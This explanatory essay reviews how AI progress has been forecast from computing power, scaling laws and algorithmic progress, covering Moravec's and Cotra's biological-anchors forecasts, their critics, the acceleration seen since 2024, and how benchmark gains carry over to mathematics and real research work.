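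There is better evidence that computing was a cause at all. Weather forecasters can run the same calculation for two hours instead of one and check whether the forecast improves, and they have to show such results to get money for bigger machines.

The oil figures are the weakest. The researchers had planned to study four companies but kept only BP, because two of the others had too few data points and the third had implausible ones. They found that with computing held constant, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out. BP's computing power grew by about a quarter of an order of magnitude a year. At 43 points per order of magnitude, that growth would add about 11 points a year, which is not quite enough to offset the decline.

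Diminishing returns could also limit machines that design better machines. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor √2 times as intelligent as itself, a gain of about 40 percent. The next generation would gain only 19 percent, and intelligence would level off at twice that of the first AI. The square is a guess, however, and if difficulty rose only in proportion to intelligence, the growth would not level off.

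The essayist Gwern rejects the argument that diminishing returns imply weak AI, partly because a small advantage in ability can produce a large advantage in results. In chess, for example, a player rated 242 points above an opponent wins about 80 percent of the available points, and a player with a hundred times the opponent's computing power wins 94 percent.

### Better methods on the same machine

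Grace studied algorithmic progress, the other source of improvement, in six areas. She found that it had contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware and usually came in small steps. Chess and Go programs had both improved steadily for decades, and hardware accounted for roughly half the gain.

Her figure for chess is much lower than the 88 percent that Thompson and colleagues found. They measured how closely ratings followed computing power, while she tried to isolate how much hardware had contributed. She describes her estimates as very noisy, but the chess program on the 1994 computer suggests that her figure is closer to the truth.

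The rate of progress varied widely. In competitions for programs that solve logic puzzles, performance improved by only 5 to 15 percent a year. Programs for a type of planning problem roughly doubled in speed every year, but Grace points out that researchers drew attention to those problems after the improvement had happened. For one kind of physics simulation, faster computers gave a thousandfold speedup between 1970 and 1995, and better methods gave a further ten-millionfold speedup. She warns that published examples tend to be the successes, and that easily measured qualities probably improve faster than others. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats her overall estimate "with low confidence".

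Like Kurzweil, researchers often multiply the gains from hardware by the gains from better methods, and they call compute adjusted for better methods "effective compute". But the two gains aren't independent, because some methods work well only on large machines, and researchers can't discover how good those methods are until the machines exist. Grace's report gives an example. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and his students entered a contest in recognizing objects in photographs and got 15 percent wrong, while everyone else got about 25 percent wrong. The computer scientist Yann LeCun explained that they had used his "good old convolutional net", a design from the 1980s, and credited their success to running it very efficiently on GPUs.

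### Scaling laws

For language models, researchers can estimate the effect of computing power much more precisely, because they can train a series of models that differ mainly in size. They measure error by the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50 percent, 2.3 if it was 10 percent, and zero if it was 100 percent. The reported figure is the average over a large amount of text.

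In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they increased compute, data and model size, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. Later versions of their formula look like this:

L = E + k × C^(−γ)

L is the loss and C is the compute used in training. E is the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because nobody can always guess the next word of a text they haven't read. The second term is the avoidable error, where k sets its size and γ sets how fast it shrinks as compute grows. This term is a power law, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by the same fraction.

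In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, estimated E at about 1.7. Their estimates imply a γ of about 0.15, so ten times the compute multiplies the avoidable error by 10^(−0.15), or about 0.71. The table starts from a made-up model with an avoidable error of 0.50. Its last column converts the loss back into the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token.

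| Compute | Avoidable error | Total loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2.20 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.95 | 14% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 1.88 | 15% |
| No limit | 0 | 1.70 | 18% |

Ten times the compute removes 29 percent of the avoidable error, which is only 7 percent of the total error. Halving the avoidable error takes a hundred times the compute. These figures assume that developers also increase the training data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that many earlier models were too big for the amount of text they were trained on, and that model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

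Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, relies on this regularity in a talk published as *Import AI 458* (2026). He expects progress to continue because performance grows "somewhat predictably" with compute and data, and because companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centers. The regularity is real, but cheaper chips alone would increase compute slowly. If performance per dollar doubles every two years, a fixed budget takes about six and a half years to buy ten times the compute (one row of the table). AI companies have moved much faster by also spending more and improving their methods.

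A straight-line formula can give absurd results where a power law does not. Grace cites studies of speech transcription in which errors fell by a fixed number of points each time the training data grew by the same factor. Extending the lines gave zero errors after 600,000 to 10 million hours of recordings. In 2022, OpenAI trained its Whisper transcription model on 680,000 hours of more varied recordings than those studies used, and it still made mistakes.

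### From lower error to new abilities

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model can gain an important ability while its loss barely changes. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to an arithmetic problem. If the probability a model gives to the right answer rises from 0.1 percent to nearly 100 percent, the model has learned arithmetic, but its average loss falls by only 0.007. That is about a twentieth of the improvement between the first two rows of the table.

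Steady improvement on each step of a task can also produce a sudden jump in success on the whole task. If a task takes twenty steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time finishes about 1 percent of its attempts. At 90 percent per step it finishes 12 percent, and at 99 percent it finishes 82 percent. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many abilities seemed to appear abruptly in larger models because of this kind of all-or-nothing scoring. A forecaster who measured the individual steps might have predicted these abilities, but would first have had to choose the right task to measure.

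OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives examples of both success and failure in extrapolation. The company accurately predicted the model's final loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selected set of programming problems. Another test asked whether a bet had been wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they got bigger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and did very well, which nobody could have predicted from the loss curve.

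### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton made the strongest general case for computing power in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective".

Sutton describes a pattern that has recurred in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of the subject into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do, but then progress stalls. Eventually a simpler method based on search or learning, which improves as computers get cheaper, overtakes theirs. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because the losing approach was the one researchers had based on their own understanding.

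Sutton agrees with Allen and Greaves that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex. They concluded from this that intelligent machines were a long way off. Sutton argued that researchers should stop trying to write those contents down and instead build systems that can discover them.

Rodney Brooks replied within days that people were still contributing their ingenuity, but to different parts of the work. LeCun's convolutional network is a good example. People designed it to search for the same small patterns in every part of an image, so it doesn't have to learn what a cat looks like separately in each corner of the picture. The 2012 result therefore supports both Brooks and the view he was answering, because an old human design won once it had enough computing power.

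Later work on images supported Sutton. In 2020, Google researchers trained a transformer with very little built-in knowledge of images. It did worse than convolutional networks with about a million training pictures and better with 300 million. Enough data had replaced the human design, though people still had to supply that data. Sutton said in a 2025 interview that language models might not be a clean example of his lesson, since they depend so heavily on text that people wrote.

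A more serious problem for forecasting is that Sutton identified the successful methods in hindsight. Many general methods use a lot of computation without getting much better. Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs, an older type of language model, made little use of anything more than about a hundred tokens back, while transformers kept improving as they read further. A forecaster in 2016 could have used chip prices to estimate how much computation researchers would soon be able to afford, but not to predict that somebody would invent the transformer a year later.

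## What happened when forecasters used computing power to date human-level AI?

The two best-known forecasts of this kind missed in opposite directions. In 1988, Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI around 2010, which was too early. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra gave a median date of 2052, which now looks about twenty years too late. Both forecast hardware fairly well, but Moravec underestimated how much computation human-level AI would take, and Cotra underestimated how fast better methods would reduce that amount.

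### The computer arrived on time

Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* used the method in its simplest form. He estimated, by scaling up from the retina, that a computer would need about 10 trillion calculations a second to match the brain. He then extended a graph of computer speeds, which showed supercomputers reaching that level around 2010. By 1998 he had raised his estimate tenfold, and he expected cheap computers to reach the new figure in the 2020s.

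Supercomputers passed 10 trillion calculations a second well before 2010, but nobody had a program that could make them think like a person. An error in the estimate of the brain's computing power had seemed harmless because, when speeds double every year, even a hundredfold mistake moves the forecast date by only about seven years.

Moravec estimated how fast a computer must be to run a mind, but left out the computing needed to train it. Today's AI developers use most of a model's computing for training, at least until customers start using the model. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP. A machine doing 10 trillion calculations a second would have needed more than 300 years to train GPT-3, which was still far from human-level.

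### From a brain to a number

Cotra's forecast was about training. She worked at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds work on AI safety, which asked her in 2020 to estimate when human-level AI would arrive, as Scott Alexander recounts in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Her actual target was a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did if people ran many copies of it. She broke the problem into three steps:

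1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train such a model with the methods of 2020.
2. Estimate how much compute a leading project could afford in each later year, counting better methods as extra compute.
3. Find the year when the second number reaches the first.

In the first step, she treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. That question has no single answer, so she used six different ones, which she called biological anchors. Epoch AI summarized them in 2022.

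Two of the anchors are based on counts of the calculations done by nervous systems. The lifetime anchor starts from the number one brain performs from birth to age 32, about 10²⁷ FLOP. Cotra raised this to 10²⁸, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than nature's. The evolution anchor is the number performed by every nervous system since the first neurons. She assumed that about 10²¹ ancestral creatures were alive at any time and that the average one had the computing power of a nematode, a tiny worm.

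The other four anchors start from the brain's speed and estimate how much training a network of that size would need:

training compute = calculations per subjective second × horizon × number of training examples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, or three to four words when reading. The horizon is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is very short for a model that predicts the next word, but might be months for one that runs a company. To illustrate with round numbers, multiplying 10¹⁶ calculations per subjective second by a horizon of 10⁵ seconds (about a day) and 10¹³ examples gives 10³⁴ FLOP. A horizon of 100 days raises the total to 10³⁶ FLOP.

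| Anchor | Basis | Central estimate (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain, birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% | 30% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 60% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% | 80% |
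| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 90% |
| None of these is enough | | higher | 10% | 100% |

The estimates span thirteen orders of magnitude. The running total passes 50 percent in the medium-horizon row, so the median requirement was roughly 10³⁵ FLOP. At that median, a transformative model would need about twelve orders of magnitude more computation than GPT-3.

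### Twelve orders of magnitude

Cotra expected companies to increase their spending quickly until 2025. After that, she assumed three slower trends:

- Spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the richest country.
- The price of compute would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling by six orders of magnitude.
- Better methods would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years.

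Together, these rates multiply effective compute by 2.4 to 2.6 a year. At 2.4, growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 32 years, from 2020 to 2052. Higher spending accounts for about five of the twelve, cheaper chips for four, and better methods for three.

Cotra's full model, with its caps and probabilities, gave nearly the same date. It put the chance of a transformative model at about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100, with a median of 2052. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post announcing her work, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and asked readers not to share just the key graphs.

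One reader of that post called it the best thing anyone had written on the subject and compared it to a climate model, which works from causes instead of extending a line of past temperatures. The comparison is only partly right, because Cotra replaced one trend with several but still had to extrapolate each of them. Separating the trends does let critics see exactly where they disagree.

### Could the anchors have pointed anywhere?

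Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued about such forecasts since the 1990s, thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake in a more elaborate form. In his view, the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires given that knowledge. Forecasters can graph the first, but they can barely measure the second and know almost nothing about the third. An error about any one of them is enough to make the predicted date wrong.

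He thought biology could not supply the missing number. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would use that to predict the power consumption of the first intelligent machine. Combining several such estimates, he argued, does not help if none of them is related to how engineers will build the machine.

Yudkowsky also used the past to test the assumption that better methods halve the compute needed every two to three years. At that rate, ten years of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 10 to 32. Yudkowsky used 8 to 16, and concluded that, if the assumption held, researchers in 2006 should have been able to build a professional-level Go program with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion in 2016. He found that absurd, because deep learning had hardly begun in 2006. Researchers have since measured a threefold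 improvement each year, which would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 59,000 over ten years.

Yudkowsky concluded that an estimate based on current methods will usually be too high, because researchers look for methods that need less computing power and rarely forget the ones they find. If the known route would take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a shorter one first. Moravec's estimate from biology doesn't fit this rule, since it was too low, but Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's was too high.

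His other complaint, that AI forecasters always choose a date about thirty years away, is weaker. Cotra's median fits that pattern, but Moravec's date was 22 years away, and a forecast of thirty years can still be correct.

The anchors allowed a wide range of dates. One reader replaced the inputs in Cotra's spreadsheet with inputs they found more realistic and got a median of about 2030. A critic objected that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, "the intuition comes first" and people then look for inputs to match. The reader answered that working through the model had changed their intuition.

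The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist focused on the inputs, arguing that the whole report came down to the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If computers keep getting cheaper, people will eventually be able to pay for even a rerun of evolution. Cotra did assume a lower limit on prices, but at her rate they would not have reached it until about 2070, long after her median date. However, cheaper chips account for only a third of the growth she needed.

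Nostalgebraist also pointed out, almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast for better methods had little support. Cotra had acknowledged this herself, saying that of the four main parts of her model, it was the one she had "spent the least time thinking about". He complained that she had "spent time on the wrong things".

### Thirty percent or two hundred

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander reviews the forecast using figures from John Crox, who had compared a later version of the model with Epoch AI's measurements. Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, but she had left out the length of training runs, which was growing. Her largest mistake was about algorithmic progress. She expected it to raise efficiency by about 30 percent a year, but the measured figure was 200 percent, which means the same chips and training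 time gave three times as much effective compute each year.

Cotra's main evidence was a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. It measured how much compute six image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019 needed to match the first of them, AlexNet, which had won the 2012 contest for Geoffrey Hinton's team. The newest needed 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model. She reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a simple image test, but not at a model that nobody had built, and that such a model might need progress on several problems at once.

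Alexander blames the test. Later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks and hard ones. By 2019 researchers had found most of the easy ways to match AlexNet with less computing power, while the methods behind the best language models still had plenty of room to improve.

The table shows how this changes the date. The first five rows keep Cotra's long-run rates for spending and chip prices and change only the rate of algorithmic progress. The last row also uses Epoch AI's measured growth in physical compute, 3.6-fold a year.

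| Algorithmic progress | Gain in efficiency per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cross twelve orders of magnitude | Arrival, starting in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 3 years (Cotra, slow end) | 26% | 2.4-fold | 32 | 2052 |
| Halving every 2 years (Cotra, fast end) | 41% | 2.6-fold | 28 | 2048 |
| Halving every 16 months (image recognition) | 68% | 3.1-fold | 24 | 2044 |
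| Halving every 13 months (fastest rate Cotra cited) | 90% | 3.5-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| Measured rate | 200% | 5.6-fold | 16 | 2036 |
| Measured rate and measured physical compute | 200% | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

Correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone brings the date forward by 16 years. That correction would not have been easy to make in 2020, because even the fastest rate in the evidence Cotra cited brings the date forward only to 2042. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, criticized her for using single values instead of ranges for quantities such as the price trend. A range for algorithmic progress would have shown how much the date depended on it, but would have included the true rate only if she had extended it well beyond the published studies.

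Alexander may have repeated a figure by mistake. He writes that Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and he gives the same figure for the measured growth in physical compute. Growth at that rate would cross the twelve orders of magnitude by about 2042, ten years before Cotra's median. Her long-run rates imply growth of 2.4- to 2.6-fold a year, and Davidson's original settings imply about 2.5-fold. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the error (in orders of magnitude) if Cotra expected 3.6-fold growth, but a little over half if she expected 2.4-fold. In the second case, most of the rest comes from the slowdown in spending that she assumed after 2025.

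### How much should the corrected date count for?

Alexander considers the history encouraging. Crox found that Davidson's version gives 2030 when it uses Epoch AI's numbers, close to the date many forecasters now expect. A forecaster with better figures in 2020 would have reached a date that almost nobody else took seriously at the time. Alexander still concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project".

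However, agreement with current opinion is weak confirmation. Today's forecasters have watched the same growth in compute that went into the correction, so the two dates are hardly independent. The corrected model has passed a test of its inputs, but we don't yet know whether the predicted amount of effective compute will produce a transformative AI model.

The amount of computing power required also matters more than Alexander suggests. He argues that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out and that the differences between horizons matter little over twelve orders of magnitude. But the short and long horizons are five orders of magnitude apart, which is 13 years at Cotra's rate of growth, though only about five at 10.7-fold a year. The estimate for evolution matters much less. Alexander's figure of 10⁴⁵ FLOP is ten thousand times Epoch AI's, but choosing between them barely changes the median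 because both are far above it.

In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson assumed that researchers would reach human-level AI by improving and enlarging the existing kind of model. When another researcher updated his calculation in early 2025, faster growth in compute and algorithms moved the date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The researcher also judged that AI could already do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research, and therefore cut the compute required for full automation from 10³⁶ FLOP to about 10³². That change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, and both changes together moved it to late 2028.

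So a rough judgment about how much research AI could do in 2024 had a bigger effect than years of measurements of chips, spending and algorithms. That supports Yudkowsky's complaint about the third unknown, even though this estimate was based on the performance of real AI systems rather than on worms.

A critic of Alexander's partial defense made a harsher case the same month, arguing that averaging several estimates cancels out errors only if the process that produces them is sound. More than 90 percent of the calculation in the evolution anchor happens in nematodes, which the critic thought should have cast doubt on the rest. The critic compared this to an economist's forecast that gives a tenth of its probability to one impossible event and another tenth to its opposite. A careful reader would stop trusting the economist, even if the median looked sensible.

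The two also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's new paradigm has arrived. Alexander counts only two real breaks in the record. Training runs began growing faster around 2010, and time horizons began growing faster around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. He thinks the second break was too small to be the kind of breakthrough Yudkowsky had in mind, but the critic thinks it was that kind of breakthrough. Progress sped up even though GPT-5 probably took less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, while each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Someone replying to the critic sided with Alexander, arguing that long reasoning soon becomes more expensive than hiring people and so can't replace larger training runs for long.

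Finally, the critic argues that Cotra's forecast was wrong and Yudkowsky's was much better. Yudkowsky deserves credit for correctly saying that her date was too late. But he offered no date of his own, so there is less to check. Cotra presented her forecast in a form that let Crox find the mistake and calculate how much it had affected the result. She had already moved her median to 2040 in 2022.

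### How fast do methods really improve?

Several estimates support the threefold figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares three for language models. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given result halves every 8 months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency grows fourfold a year, and Gundlach and colleagues calculated about threefold a year from the falling price of using AI models. These estimates amount to halving times of 6 to 8 months.

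The newest detailed estimate is higher and much less certain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) started by putting 179 models on one scale, using 1,324 scores on 38 benchmarks. Models' scores are hard to compare directly because different models take different tests. But if some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second is, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

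They then separated compute from methods with a simple equation:

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here log is the natural logarithm, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that one company had trained with the same recipe, so that compute was the main difference. k averaged 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same improvement from compute alone would take e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, times as much compute, so methods were improving about sixfold a year.

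The estimate of k comes from just three families of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. The families give efficiency gains of 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold a year. Statistical uncertainty widens the range to between no improvement and 50-fold.

That makes a large difference to any date. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year, crossing twelve orders of magnitude takes nine years at the central estimate, 22 years at the low end of the range and a little over five at the high end. Cotra's 30 percent is within this range, near the bottom, so the better evidence against it is that several other methods give a threefold or fourfold gain.

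There may be no single rate of improvement in methods. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods help small and large models equally, because they didn't have enough data to check. But the 2012 image contest suggests that some methods need big machines.

### Faster since 2024

Ho and colleagues found that leading models improved on the same capability scale by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards, nearly twice as fast. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is about 0.55 units.

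This is only suggestive on its own. When the researchers ran their detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. The measured speedup, a factor of 1.95, also fell just short of their twofold threshold for an acceleration.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data, used each to predict the next six months, and then repeated this with a little more data each time. A curve could not do well just by matching the data it was fitted to, as the earlier S-curve fitted to fifteen models had.

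Three of the four measures tested showed strong evidence of acceleration: METR's time horizons, a general index of capability and a mathematics index. The fourth, an index based on unusual machine-learning problems, did not. Two separate straight lines described the data best, one for models trained to reason and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact rate remains uncertain.

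The fourth measure showed no speedup. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not aimed their recent training at that kind of task. The three measures that showed a speedup consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can automatically check answers and reward the model for correct ones. The fourth measure also had fewer early results, which would make a speedup harder to detect.

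AI may now be contributing to the speedup. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before they had AI. In a July entry in METR's *Notes* (2026), Thomas Kwa calculates that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled what individual researchers at Anthropic could achieve. That fits METR's separate finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. The amount of code merged is an indirect measure of research progress, because researchers also have to choose the right experiments and wait for the results.

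### Lines that break upward

Faster progress contradicts predictions of a plateau, but it also counts against simple extrapolation, which assumes that a trend's slope will stay the same. If the slope doubles, the forecast is wrong, just as it would be if the slope had halved. Cotra's long-run rates for algorithmic progress and spending growth were both too low, and together these errors made the forecast date about twenty years too late.

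The error grows quickly. A forecaster in early 2024 who extended the trend up to then would have expected leading models to gain about 1.1 units over three years, but at the later slope they would gain 2.1. Ho and colleagues found that their scale tracks time horizons fairly closely, and by their conversion, models gaining 2.1 units could do tasks about 40 times longer than the forecaster would have expected.

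The break also leaves open which slope to use next. Another 1.65 units, or three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, would take 4.7 years at the rate before April 2024, 3 years at the average rate and 2.4 years at the recent rate. Choosing a rate requires a view about what caused the change and whether it will continue.

The speedup came from new ways of training models, which developers could use at that scale because companies were spending far more. Chips did not cause it, since their performance per dollar rose steadily from 2023 to 2025. A chart of computer hardware, like the one Kurzweil uses, would therefore have shown nothing unusual.

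The trend in algorithmic progress depends on rapidly growing effort, as Moore's law did. In Davidson's model, each doubling of research inputs (researchers and the compute for their experiments) produces 1.25 doublings of efficiency. To triple efficiency every year, companies have to increase those inputs about 2.4-fold each year. Research effort on algorithms is growing much faster than it ever did for chips.

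*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) applies this reasoning to METR's trend. In its model, time horizons depend on compute and algorithms, and finding better algorithms depends on the compute available for experiments. If spending slows, companies can't enlarge their training runs as quickly, and they also discover better methods more slowly.

AI could weaken that link by doing the research and getting more out of the same chips. The paper's assumptions rule out the extreme case, in which software keeps improving itself at an accelerating rate without more hardware, though the paper acknowledges that this is open to dispute. Forethought, a research group that studies this possibility, estimates that efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI has taken over AI research. That equals 6 to 16 years of progress at the recent pace of about tenfold a year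 in effective compute, but it could arrive much sooner.

Without such help, the growth of recent years would be hard to sustain. If spending stopped rising, training compute and research inputs would each grow only as fast as chips improve, about 1.5-fold a year. By Davidson's formula, algorithms would then improve about 1.7-fold a year and effective compute would grow about 2.5-fold, almost exactly the rate Cotra originally assumed. Effective compute has grown 10.7-fold a year for six years, covering about half of her twelve orders of magnitude. The other half would take until about 2032 at that pace, or until about 2041 at 2.5-fold a year.

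## Do trends on AI tests carry over to harder problems?

AI's progress on tests has carried over quickly to other problems whose answers a computer can check, including some of the hardest in mathematics. It has carried over less well to ordinary office work, where the tasks AI can do reliably are much shorter than its test results suggest. Driverless cars reached the public years later than their developers promised. But in most fields researchers have measured, AI is improving at a similar pace, even where it started far behind.

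### Two hours of programming, two minutes of clicking

METR built its time-horizon chart mostly from programming tasks. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) took published scores from benchmarks in other fields, estimated how long each task takes a person, and calculated the task length at which each model would succeed half the time.

In software, competitive programming, mathematics contests and science questions, the best models of spring 2025 had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when they had to operate a computer or web browser as a person does. The median task in OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, takes a person less than two minutes, yet the best systems in 2025 failed more than half of the tasks. OSWorld's creators traced 75 percent of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, but clicking was only part of the problem,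 because models also did badly on a benchmark that let them read a web page's code instead of looking at the screen.

The growth rates were much closer together than the horizons themselves. Horizons doubled every two to six months in the four strongest fields, and about as fast in computer use. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind programming. Tesla's self-driving software was the exception, as its horizon doubled only about every 20 months. At that pace, a 50-fold improvement takes more than nine years.

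METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential, though some estimates are rough. Many benchmarks don't include data on how long their tasks take people. For one mathematics exam, METR's Thomas Kwa, who had taken it four times in high school, assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest. When METR had only a model's overall score, it assumed that success falls with task length as steeply as on its own tasks.

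In some fields, a time horizon is a poor measure of ability because longer tasks aren't much harder. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82 percent of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67 percent about videos of half an hour to an hour. Extending that trend gives a time horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but this doesn't mean the model could do 16 hours of work, since a question about a long video may concern only a few moments of it. Price was also a poor measure of difficulty on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where OpenAI's o1 did about as well on expensive jobs as on cheap ones.

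The fields weren't a random sample, either. METR suspects that people tend to write benchmarks for abilities that AI is about to gain, and nearly all benchmark tasks are easy to score. The benchmarks barely test the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. In a January note, METR (2026) repeated that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude.

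### Thirty-two open problems

Mathematics is the clearest case of a hard field in which AI improved quickly. In late 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of hundreds of original, expert-level problems, and the best models solved about 2 percent of them. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, predicted that the hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years at least". By September 2026, models were solving 94 percent of the benchmark, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026).

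Benchmark problems have known answers. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by the LessWrong user djbinder, looks instead at open problems, ranked by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. Extrapolating from the rate at which humans had solved them would have predicted fewer than one a year.

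This count is more convincing than a company's list of its own successes because the ranking also includes the problems that AI has not solved. The ranking also let djbinder test the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which can sometimes come from a huge search with little understanding. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

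In November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI #196*, the computer-checked proof was 17.4 million lines long, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000.

Mathematicians don't have to read a proof to know that it is correct if it is written as code in a language called Lean. A program checks the code and accepts each step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. When developers train an AI model, the program can check millions of practice proofs, and they reward the model for those that pass. When the model works on a new problem, it can make many attempts, and the program can pick out a correct one. If a single attempt succeeds one time in a thousand, 5,000 independent attempts have a 99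 percent chance of including at least one success. In a field with no such program, someone would have to find the about five correct answers among the 5,000.

An ability that looks negligible in one attempt can be enough in mathematics, where software such as Lean can check many attempts, but not in a field where an expert must judge each answer. A checker doesn't make every problem solvable. P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve, was still open in early December. Mathematicians also can't use Lean to decide which conjectures are worth proving.

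### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI

Most work is less tidy than proving a theorem. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, that goals change, and that people may disagree about whether the result is any good. METR had rated its original tasks for messiness and found that AI did worse on the messier ones. But Todd notes that AI was improving at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, which suggests that it will also learn to do messy work, but later. None of those tasks was as messy as original research. METR also found that models did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

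Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that the gap between AI's performance on tests and in real work is much larger than forecasters assume. In November 2026, he used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time in the companies' own research. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Projections from benchmarks were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

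Those projections are estimates based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score drawn from many benchmarks, and a rule of thumb that five more points double the 80 percent horizon. The longest 80 percent horizon that Naam cites from METR's own chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. The rest of the 33-fold gap comes from projecting forward to newer models.

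The company figures involve estimates too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had done what researchers asked. It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with unclear outcomes. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group had needed at least one human intervention.

The first two rows of the table give the success rates from OpenAI's November update, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The other two rows come from drawing a METR-style curve through those rates, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

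| OpenAI's internal research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
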